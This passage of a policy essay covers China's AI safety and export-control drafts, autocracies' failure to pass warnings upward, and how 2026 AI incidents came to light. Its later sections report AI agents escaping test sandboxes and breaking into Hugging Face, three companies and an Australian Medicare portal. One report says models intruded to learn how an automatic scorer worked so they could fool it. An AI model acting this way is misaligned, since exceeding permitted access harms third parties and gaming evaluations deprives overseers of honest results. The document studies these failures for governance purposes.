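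A mandatory national standard for agent safety would have more force. China had begun drafting one by September 2026, and Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, told CNA it would be the first of its kind in the world. The technical committee behind the framework published a guide to using agents securely in July and opened another, on developing them, for comment on September 18. Zhao notes that neither guide is mandatory. Officials have also drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code.

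Voluntary guidance has so far produced only partial disclosure. Five of China's ten leading AI companies published safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a Concordia AI count reported by NDTV. Others may test privately, as DeepSeek reportedly does.

### The export-control draft

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) invited comments until November 15. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies whose export would be prohibited and 17 whose export would require a licence.

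The licence requirement would cover the core technology of the largest or best models, including their weights (the trained parameters), source code and architecture. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains the three thresholds, any one of which would be enough to bring a model under the rule:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, to train it. California uses the same number in its AI safety law. No Chinese model released by October 20 had reached it, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as much.
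- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so they often build large models that use only a small part of the network for each task. Counting operations makes such models look weaker than they are, which a count of parameters avoids.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation. The ranking could concern overall performance, but also usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

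These thresholds resemble those in Western proposals to limit dangerous training, but the Chinese draft uses them only to decide what may be exported. A company could train a model of any size and use it freely in China. The ministry told Xinhua that it does not count access through an app, website or API as an export, so foreigners could keep using a restricted model that way. A criminal abroad could therefore misuse the model without anyone breaking the export rule.

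The ministry does give safety as a reason. Its spokesperson speaks of keeping AI under human control and dangerous tools away from non-state actors, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Some of the proposed bans fit that purpose. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says they cover AI that is highly successful at writing malicious code, escaping from sandboxes (sealed test environments) and copying itself. But the ministries also want to control chip designs, deepfake detectors and translation systems for languages spoken in China, which suggests they care at least as much about protecting Chinese technology and state security.

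How the draft treats open-weight models is the best guide to how much it would reduce catastrophic risk, because nobody can recall a published model. The ministries proposed lenient rules, under which companies that publish restricted technology openly would get licences automatically and anything already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk observes that this gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run more efficiently, though the timing may be a coincidence.

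Nobody outside the ministries knows how automatic the licences would be. China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, and the equivalent for imported goods usually takes ten working days. Colville thinks the aim is more to monitor releases than to obstruct them, but that the ministries could later use the same mechanism to delay or block the release of China's best open models. If they did so because a model was dangerous, that would restrain proliferation, though not training.

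One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring exporters of the listed technologies to register with MOFCOM before they sell ownership abroad, license the technology for foreign use or come under foreign control. MOFCOM can require registration in other cases. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

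Registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect, even though the comment period has ended. On November 17, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported that the consultation had closed but still described the additions as proposals. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, writing the same day, distinguished the registration duty, already in force, from the draft list. Companies may not always know whether they have to register, because the scope of the duty remained unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

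The registration rule for changes of ownership follows a case in which Beijing undid a foreign takeover. In December 2025, the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. A security review led by China's planning agency forced the parties to reverse the deal. Beijing can therefore stop a prized AI company from doing something very profitable, even after the company has left China, though in this case it did so to keep the technology out of American hands.

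### Beijing's answer to calls for pacing

On September 14, 2026, Chinese authorities released Framework 3.0, which warns about deceptive and self-improving systems, at a cybersecurity event in Jinan. Asked the same day about American calls to slow frontier AI, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a slowdown two days earlier. CNA reports that the state newspaper China Daily called other American executives' support for the idea a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and that Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

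The two positions are compatible, since a government can consider a danger real and still reject a rival's remedy for it. Zhao also reads the ministry's answer as a reply to how Amodei described China, not as a position on any specific mechanism. But Beijing has offered no pacing plan of its own. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but the article did not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

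### Why is China not slowing AI?

The American commentator Richard Hanania raised this question after Amodei's essay appeared. He observes that the Chinese state is very willing to use force against potential harms. Even the Chinese version of a trailer for the video game Grand Theft Auto 6 blurred out smoking, dancing and cleavage, although he suspects the publisher did this before anyone asked. A state this strict about a game might be expected to act on a technology that some of its own experts consider a threat to human survival.

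In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Channing Lee (2026) argues that China does debate the pace of AI. But while Americans weigh speed against safety and ask whether a model might escape human oversight, Chinese officials mostly weigh speed against control and ask whether the spread of AI will weaken the party's command of information, data and social order. Her main evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, on six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with political security and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slowing down.

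Lee's account explains the pattern of Chinese rules better than a general indifference to risk would. China regulates AI strictly where it could embarrass or destabilize the party, but lightly where it could help someone build a weapon, as Chauncey Starr's observation about autocratic risk thresholds would also predict. Max Tegmark's argument that the party would restrain AGI to keep its own power has less support so far. Chinese companies openly pursue AI that improves itself, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Either the leadership does not believe such a system could threaten its rule, or it expects to intervene in time.

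**China is behind and wants to catch up.** Chan argues that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect runaway self-improvement soon, and that policymakers seem to agree. On that view, a slowdown would hold Chinese companies back now to prevent a distant crisis, and it could make their disadvantage permanent. Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it in second place for good, and Amodei's proposal came with measures to deny China advanced chips. Being behind is probably China's strongest reason for rejecting Amodei's version of pacing, but it does not explain why the law requires no tests for biological misuse. Such tests would be far less of a burden than a pause and need not slow development.

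**Officials think they can govern AI.** Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* describes the attitude that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and detaining those responsible. China does have unusual power to do all three, as its past halts of other industries suggest. But the plan would fail against copies running abroad, and China's leading companies publish their models' weights, so people in other countries can run them. In August 2026, researchers reported that one of these open models, Kimi K3, had bypassed a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute.

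China's AI policy puts growth first. The government's "AI+" plan aims to raise the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee adds that local officials have their own reasons to build data centers and show that people are using AI, and that public military doctrine shows little sign of a group favoring restraint. The "AI+" targets reflect what Beijing wants AI to do for the economy, and distrust of Anthropic could not explain them. They help explain why China has not designed a pause of its own.

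**Chinese officials and researchers distrust the people calling for a slowdown.** Some of this distrust is sincere. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that he stays at the company partly because he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Distrust of those calling for a slowdown explains the tone of China's response to them, but a government that wanted to slow AI could still do so on its own terms.

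Tse described a milder disagreement, telling CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The text of Framework 3.0 supports his claim about the risks. But a difference in priorities is large when one government's priority is to put AI into nearly every industry. The experts may also have little influence over either country's leaders.

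### Regulators that answer to the party

If China's leaders want frontier AI, someone would have to tell them when a model is too dangerous to keep developing, and Chinese regulators are poorly placed to insist. The CAC, which reviews AI services before launch, is an organ of the Communist Party. Lee describes a rough split in which the CAC and the Ministry of State Security favor control while the planning agency and industry ministry favor speed. All of them answer to the same party leadership, so a regulator that lost an argument could not appeal to a court or a rival party.

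Negotiation between the two sides loosened the Interim Measures. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. Three months later, the CAC issued the final version together with six other agencies, including the planning agency and the industry ministry. This version required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data, and it explicitly exempted developers who do not serve the public. The changes may have made the rule more sensible, but they also left in-house development outside it.

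Researchers who worry about frontier AI have even less power. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "red lines" that models should not cross, but Lee finds that this community has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes as a coalition of existing organizations with limited resources. Outside the state, there is almost no money for such work. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* attributes this partly to the charity law, which places charities under the party's leadership and makes independent organizations hard to fund. As a result, few people in China are paid to challenge what a favored company says about its own model.

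A regulator with the leadership's support can restrain a company without being independent, as the Ant listing and the nuclear freeze showed. The nuclear case is the more encouraging precedent for AI, because the regulator could cite international safety standards, which carried more weight than its own opinion. An AI regulator has no comparable standards yet, and China has not proposed letting independent monitors into its laboratories.

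A regulator that sees a danger before the leadership does could restrain a favored company only by persuading the leaders to change their minds, which would be much easier after a visible disaster. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could turn Beijing against open-weight releases. Based on Beijing's conduct during COVID-19, she expects that it would then close off access rather than tell the rest of the world what had happened.

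## Why do warnings fail to reach the top in autocracies?

Leaders can weigh a danger only if someone describes it to them accurately. In an autocracy, the people who know about a danger often have good reasons to keep quiet. A ruler who does receive a report also has trouble telling whether it is honest.

### The dictator's dilemma

Subjects tell a ruler less when they fear him more. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the ruler's side of this problem the "dictator's dilemma", which he defined as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has (Wintrobe 2001). His chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) begins by observing that a ruler can make people praise him but cannot find out whether they mean it. The Roman emperor Nero, for example, was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every available prize, and he concluded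 that only the Greeks appreciated music.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a simple model. A popular ruler always sees a public show of support. An unpopular ruler sees one too, with a probability q that rises with repression, because frightened people hide their opinions. If the ruler starts out believing that he is popular with probability p, then after seeing a show of support he should believe it with probability

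p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 40%. In a mild regime where q is 10%, a cheering crowd should raise the ruler's confidence to 87%. In a harsh regime where q is 90%, the same crowd should raise it only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing from it.

In the model, a more powerful dictator does not necessarily have more reason to be afraid, contrary to Wintrobe's conclusion. A very repressive ruler has security forces at hand and can easily send them out, whether or not there is a threat. A moderately repressive ruler may instead risk assuming that the cheering is sincere, and sometimes he is wrong. In late 1989, a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who was visibly shocked. He was dead within four days.

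This remedy does not work for dangerous technology. A ruler who cannot tell whether the public hates him can still put soldiers on the streets, but soldiers do not help when he cannot tell whether a reactor or an AI model is safe. The closest equivalent would be to close every project that might be dangerous, but a government that wants the technology would give up far too much by doing so.

### How a warning gets lost

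Suppose an engineer finds that a state-backed system could fail catastrophically. She tells her director, who has promised the ministry that the system will be ready by year's end. He will certainly be blamed for the delay if he reports the problem, while the failure may never happen, or may happen after his promotion. So he reports a minor technical issue. The official above him, who has his own targets and cannot inspect the system, leaves the issue out of his summary. The leader can then hear that everything is on schedule without anyone having told an outright lie.

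Managers in democracies have the same motives, but more people can contradict them. Luis Martinez, an economist at the University of Chicago, told VOA (2022) that journalists scrutinize official figures, opposition legislators ask questions, and citizens can file freedom of information requests. He expected these checks to be largely absent in undemocratic regimes.

Promotions can reward officials for reporting good results rather than achieving them. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) examines how Chinese mayors enforced the one-child policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to win promotion, but a measure of performance that they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The researchers think Beijing wanted to promote able people but underestimated how hard it was to verify the mayors' reports.

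Egorov and Sonin (2024) find it surprising that dictators, who need good information to survive, almost always end up without it, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. A likely reason is that competent subordinates are more dangerous rivals.

### Growth figures and death ceilings

Researchers usually cannot read what officials send to a ruler, but they can compare what a government publishes with something it cannot easily falsify. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night, which rises with economic activity. He tested whether the same increase in light went with the same increase in reported GDP under different regimes, using data from 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

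Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in night-time light. Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. The gap remained after he accounted for differences in economic structure and development, and it was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. Light is a rough measure, and autocracies might have industries that use less of it, but a difference in industries seems less likely than exaggeration to produce that pattern.

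His study shows that governments mislead the public, but not that officials mislead their rulers, since a dictator may privately hold accurate figures. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that his province's GDP figures were unreliable and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. However, some of the distortion clearly begins below the top. Wallace (2014), in *Nighttime Lights and More*, describes growth figures from within China that jump without any matching change in the real economy. Nobody has a measure of how dangerous an AI model is that is comparable to the electricity data Li used.

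Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the reports themselves more directly in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). In 2004, China began giving each province a yearly ceiling for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. If officials had counted honestly, about as many provinces should have ended the year just above a ceiling as just below it. Fisman and Wang instead found that reported deaths in every category clustered just below the ceiling, with a sharp drop above it.

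Manipulation is the more likely explanation, because accidents are too random for real safety work to produce such a clean break, though some officials near the limit may have closed a mine or policed the roads harder in December. The ceilings may also have saved lives, since reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, but the same kind of officials supplied those counts. This implies that even a sincere attempt by the leadership to reduce accidents gave officials a new reason to hide them.

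### China's Great Famine

Mistrust of local reports did its worst damage in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) find in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that after the state took its grain from the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they estimate would have prevented deaths. Death rates were also higher in provinces that grew more food per person.

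Their explanation is that the state fixed each area's grain quota in advance, usually from harvest figures at least two years old, and took a larger share from productive areas. In 1959, output per head fell by about 15% and the quotas did not adjust. Their stylized example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food:

| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
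| Normal harvest (tons) | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota taken or received | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food left after the bad harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The more productive region goes hungry even though the country has enough food for everyone.

Meng and her colleagues could not trust the official harvest figures from those years, so they estimated production from weather, land and population. To check the death statistics, they used the 1990 census to see how many people born around the famine had survived in each county. They attribute 32 to 43% of the deaths to the inflexible quotas, so other causes, including the radical policies of the time, could explain more than half.

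Some of this inflexibility came from weak state capacity, which a poor democracy might also have had. Roads and telephone lines were bad, and about seven men in Beijing made nearly all the decisions on grain. But political purges had also removed many of the statisticians, and local leaders had long misreported their harvests, understating them to keep grain or overstating them to win promotion. These false reports gave the leadership a reason to keep fixed quotas, which did not depend on local reports but also could not be adjusted in response to accurate ones.

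One warning did reach China's leaders in July 1959, when the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine at a party meeting at Lushan, before the state collected that autumn's grain. Many leaders did not believe that output had fallen, or blamed poor enforcement of collective farming. Mao Zedong took Peng's criticism as an attack and removed him from office. The government did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. David Stasavage's judgment that the state knew about the famine and did nothing is a little too simple, because several leaders seem to have heard the truth and dismissed it.

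### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that free information prevents such disasters. He claimed in *Development as Freedom*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), that no famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy, rich or poor. A free press tells the government about hunger early, and elections give it a reason to act. His contrasting example was the Bengal famine of 1943 under British colonial rule, when the press was largely silent for months. ThePrint quotes his view that public criticism and parliamentary pressure would not have let officials think as they did.

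Critics have found exceptions to the link between democracy and avoiding famine. Crooked Timber points out that Kenya had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 were electoral democracies when many of their people starved, and some researchers also count the 1966 crisis in the Indian state of Bihar as a famine. Elections in Malawi did not prevent the government and foreign donors from relying on crop estimates that proved far too optimistic.

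The most damaging criticism is that no evidence could ever refute Sen's claim, because a defender can reply to every counterexample that the democracy was not "functioning" or that the hunger fell short of a famine. A weaker claim holds up better. No democracy has had a famine on anything like the scale of China's, and it is hard to imagine one hiding 16 million deaths from its voters. Sen accepted that the press does much less about everyday malnutrition, which kills slowly and is rarely news.

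### Chernobyl

Even the control room operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine could not see the danger. On April 26, 1986, they pressed the fourth reactor's emergency shutdown button at the end of a test. The power surged instead of falling, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

The shutdown button drove neutron-absorbing control rods into the core to slow the reaction, but a graphite section hung below each rod. When a rod started from high above the core, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived. Water also absorbs neutrons, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds. The reactor also gained power as its cooling water turned to steam, and together these two flaws could make a shutdown cause an explosion.

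Soviet engineers had seen the shutdown effect in tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 reassessment of the Chernobyl accident, the chief designers announced that they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. The operating instructions did not explain the danger. A reactor of the same type had partly melted near Leningrad in 1975, but the state kept that accident secret, so the Chernobyl operators could not learn from it. The operators made serious mistakes that night, but they did not know that the shutdown button could make things worse.

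After the explosion, officials continued to understate the danger to their superiors. The plant's director passed on a radiation reading that was only the highest level his working instruments could show. Buses began evacuating the neighboring city of Pripyat about 36 hours after the accident. The Soviet government told the public on the evening of April 28, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That August, Soviet officials told foreign experts that the operators were mainly to blame.

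Democracies can also fail to pass on warnings about known flaws, as the American nuclear industry did in a milder case. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, where a similar fault led to a partial meltdown in 1979. However, a public commission investigated Three Mile Island and published its findings within months, while the International Atomic Energy Agency took six years after Chernobyl to shift much of the blame to the reactor's design.

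### The gene-edited babies

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the CCR5 gene in human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born from the experiment. Antonio Regalado, an American journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, found documents about the trial in a Chinese registry and broke the story on November 25, 2018.

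China responded firmly, but only after the gene-edited babies had been born and the world knew about them. The authorities halted He Jiankui's research within days of the news, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos.

The case is weaker evidence of Chinese censorship than it may seem. He wanted publicity, had prepared videos and was cooperating with another news agency, so the story would have come out soon anyway. More than a hundred Chinese scientists publicly condemned the experiment the day after the news broke. Several American scientists had known of his plans and had not alerted the public either. The state could also disown him easily because his experiment was not a national project, so officials could punish him without admitting that the leadership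 had made a mistake.

### Criticism that rulers allow

Autocrats know that their officials mislead them, and some tolerate limited criticism for that reason. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argue that a dictator needs competent officials to make the economy grow, and he can learn from independent media which ones are failing. But the same media may help citizens organize against him. A ruler with plenty of oil can pay his supporters without a well-run economy, so he has less reason to take that risk. In their data, media freedom is lower where oil is plentiful, especially in autocracies.

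Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) explains how a government can get some of the benefit of investigative journalism without most of the danger. The government lets journalists investigate local corruption but adjusts how many such stories they may publish. It can allow more when social tension is low, but it allows fewer when tension is high, because a wave of bad news might then convince people that the whole system is rotten. The government therefore learns least about local corruption when discontent is greatest.

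The case of Sun Zhigang shows both the value of this arrangement and the risk to journalists. In 2003 the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported that Sun, a young migrant, had died after a beating in custody in Guangzhou. Within two months, the central government abolished the detention system that had held him. The following year, a Guangzhou court sentenced two of the newspaper's executives to long prison terms for corruption, which many Chinese journalists regarded as revenge. Journalists have since had less freedom to do such reporting. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University counted 175 investigative journalists in China in 2017, less than half as many as in 2011.

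A ruler can also learn things privately. In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, warned the party's Central Committee about shoddy construction at Chernobyl. A security service with direct access to the leadership could therefore report bad news about a prized industry, although this warning did not concern the flaws that later destroyed the reactor. Scientists can have direct access too. In March 1986, four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping to urge a national program in advanced technology, and he approved the idea two days later.

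That letter asked the leader for more technology, but when a scientist asks for less of a technology, the colleague with the best access to the leader may be the person who built it. In the early 1980s, the Soviet physicist with the easiest access to the leadership was Anatoly Aleksandrov, president of the Academy of Sciences and a member of the Central Committee. He was also the scientific head of the project that had produced the Chernobyl reactor.

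### Would a warning about a prestige AI project get through?

General warnings about AI already appear in the party's theory journal and in official guidance, and a researcher can repeat them without accusing anyone. It is much riskier to tell the leadership that a particular model, at a company it has praised, is too dangerous to finish.

The Sanmenxia Dam on the Yellow River, an earlier prestige project that Soviet engineers had helped design, suggests what might happen. In 1957 the hydrologist Huang Wanli argued against the plan through an official channel, because silt would build up behind the dam. China's leaders had already committed themselves to the project and went ahead. The authorities branded Huang a rightist the same year, though partly for a satirical story he had written. The reservoir began to fill with silt soon after the dam was completed in 1960, and the government had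 to rebuild the dam within a few years.

Lorentzen argues that Beijing tolerates reports about corrupt county officials because they help it discipline those officials. It would have less reason to tolerate a report that a leading AI company had built something dangerous, because that would reflect badly on the leaders who had chosen to support the company. The engineers who know most would also depend on the company for their careers, and local officials who had promised growth from AI would have reason to play the problem down. If Beijing gave companies a yearly limit on AI incidents, reported incidents would probably soon settle just below it, as reported deaths did under the death ceilings.

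Some features of China's system could help warnings reach the top. Several companies compete at the frontier, and each would gain if officials heard that a rival's model was unsafe. The Ministry of State Security is less invested in AI growth than the planning agency, and like the KGB, it has its own access to the leadership. It would probably pass on evidence that a model threatened the party's control, but its officers might not recognize a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

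Foreigners may be the most reliable source of specific warnings. A Swedish plant's monitors detected the Chernobyl fallout, and an American journalist exposed He Jiankui's experiment. Researchers abroad can also download China's open-weight models and test them, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3. But they can test these models only after release, and Chinese leaders who distrust American calls for caution may dismiss a foreign warning even when it is true.

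## Do scientists, whistleblowers and reporters catch AI dangers early in open societies?

Four incidents in 2026 show how quickly open societies learn about dangerous AI behavior. In each, AI systems from an American company got into someone else's computers, mostly during safety tests. None is known to have caused serious harm, so in one sense the public learned of the danger early, before a catastrophe. But as far as the public knows, only one victim caught the intrusion itself, and the other three cases stayed hidden for about three months or longer.

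| Incident | Date of event | Who noticed | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 8–13 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21 | 8 days to publication, 13 to the admission |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Anthropic, on July 23–24 | Anthropic, on July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google model's entry into three companies | May | Unclear; a testing contractor says it told the labs in late July | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it on September 18 | About four months |
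| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, by August 12 | Australia's prime minister, on September 23 | 84 days to notify the government, 97 to tell the public |

### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face stopped an attack on its systems and disclosed it within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected its data, and found evidence of its responsibility only on July 20. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI worked this out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and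 heard that they had already been revoked. In its admission, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which may be accurate, but Hugging Face had already ended the attack and made it public by then.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. The staff on call let the test continue after the alert, and the main attack began 11 days later. A free press could not have helped then, because only OpenAI's staff knew about the warnings.

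Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its records on July 23 and within a day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27 and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during tests by Irregular, an Israeli firm that also ran the Anthropic tests. Irregular told all the laboratories concerned in late July, according to a statement in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. Google decided that the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google did notify the companies,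 and a spokesperson said in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* that it also notified authorities.

OpenAI notified the Australian government nearly three months after an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to June 18 and the notification to September 10, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12. So apparently nobody knew about the access for up to 55 days, and OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told Australia.

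OpenAI then sent its warning to a public inbox for security tips, where no one read it for almost 36 hours. Officials confirmed the flaw on September 15, took the portal offline that evening and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on September 19. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The government's systems had never detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would examine why.

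### What companies disclosed unprompted

Hugging Face's notice probably mattered more than any other disclosure because it led to several others. OpenAI admitted its part five days later. Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's admission, and Irregular alerted its other clients at about the same time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a retrospective review of billions of runs. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to publish, and once it had, its competitors had good reason to check their own records before a reporter asked.

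Each company decided for itself how much to tell the public. Anthropic and Google had similar incidents through the same contractor, and apparently learned of them within days of each other. Anthropic disclosed its incident six days after finding it, while Google said nothing publicly for weeks, until a newspaper had the story. California requires developers to report the most serious incidents to a state office, but does not require them to tell the public.

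A company that voluntarily discloses an incident is also the first to interpret it. Anthropic argued that its breaches were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's. Those arguments may be right, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's description of its own transcripts. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems.

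### Evaluators who need the company's permission

METR had already warned about this kind of behavior in May 2026, when it published a study of 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their best internal models and unpublished information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This is the best example from 2026 of outside scientists catching a danger early, since anyone could read about such escapes two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The study evidently did not make OpenAI's staff cautious enough to stop the test in June.

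After the attack, OpenAI invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

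METR and Redwood corrected the public record after their visit. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood concluded that the models could already produce answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

However, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's work to events between July 7 and July 13. That left out the June alert, the decision to carry on, and the days after the attack when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. OpenAI covered those periods in its own report and, to its credit, admitted the missed warnings. But an outsider should judge how a company responds to a warning, and METR and Redwood had no power to insist on doing so.

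Other evaluations came with stricter conditions. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but an evaluator in that position still has a reason to be tactful, because the company can choose someone else next time.

Uninvited researchers have even less access. Stanford HAI warns that they can lose their accounts for breaking a company's rules during good-faith tests. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that neither Britain nor the United States required companies to admit outside researchers, and that the EU's AI Act required developers to test their models but set no minimum conditions for outside access. Even Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, had to request the agents' records,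 and eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it too tests closed American models by agreement with the companies. In its July admission, OpenAI cited the Institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two behind the attack, were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. A public body had therefore measured the relevant ability, but it was not present when OpenAI ran its own tests.

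METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. There is a precedent in the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records and decides for itself which events matter. The closest equivalent for AI so far is state attorneys general. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents.

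### Reporters and legislators

The press forced a disclosure in only one of the four cases, when The Wall Street Journal reported on Gemini. Google had already decided not to announce the incident, so the public might never have heard about it otherwise. But reporters can only publish what someone reveals, and nobody seems to have told a reporter about any of these incidents while they were happening.

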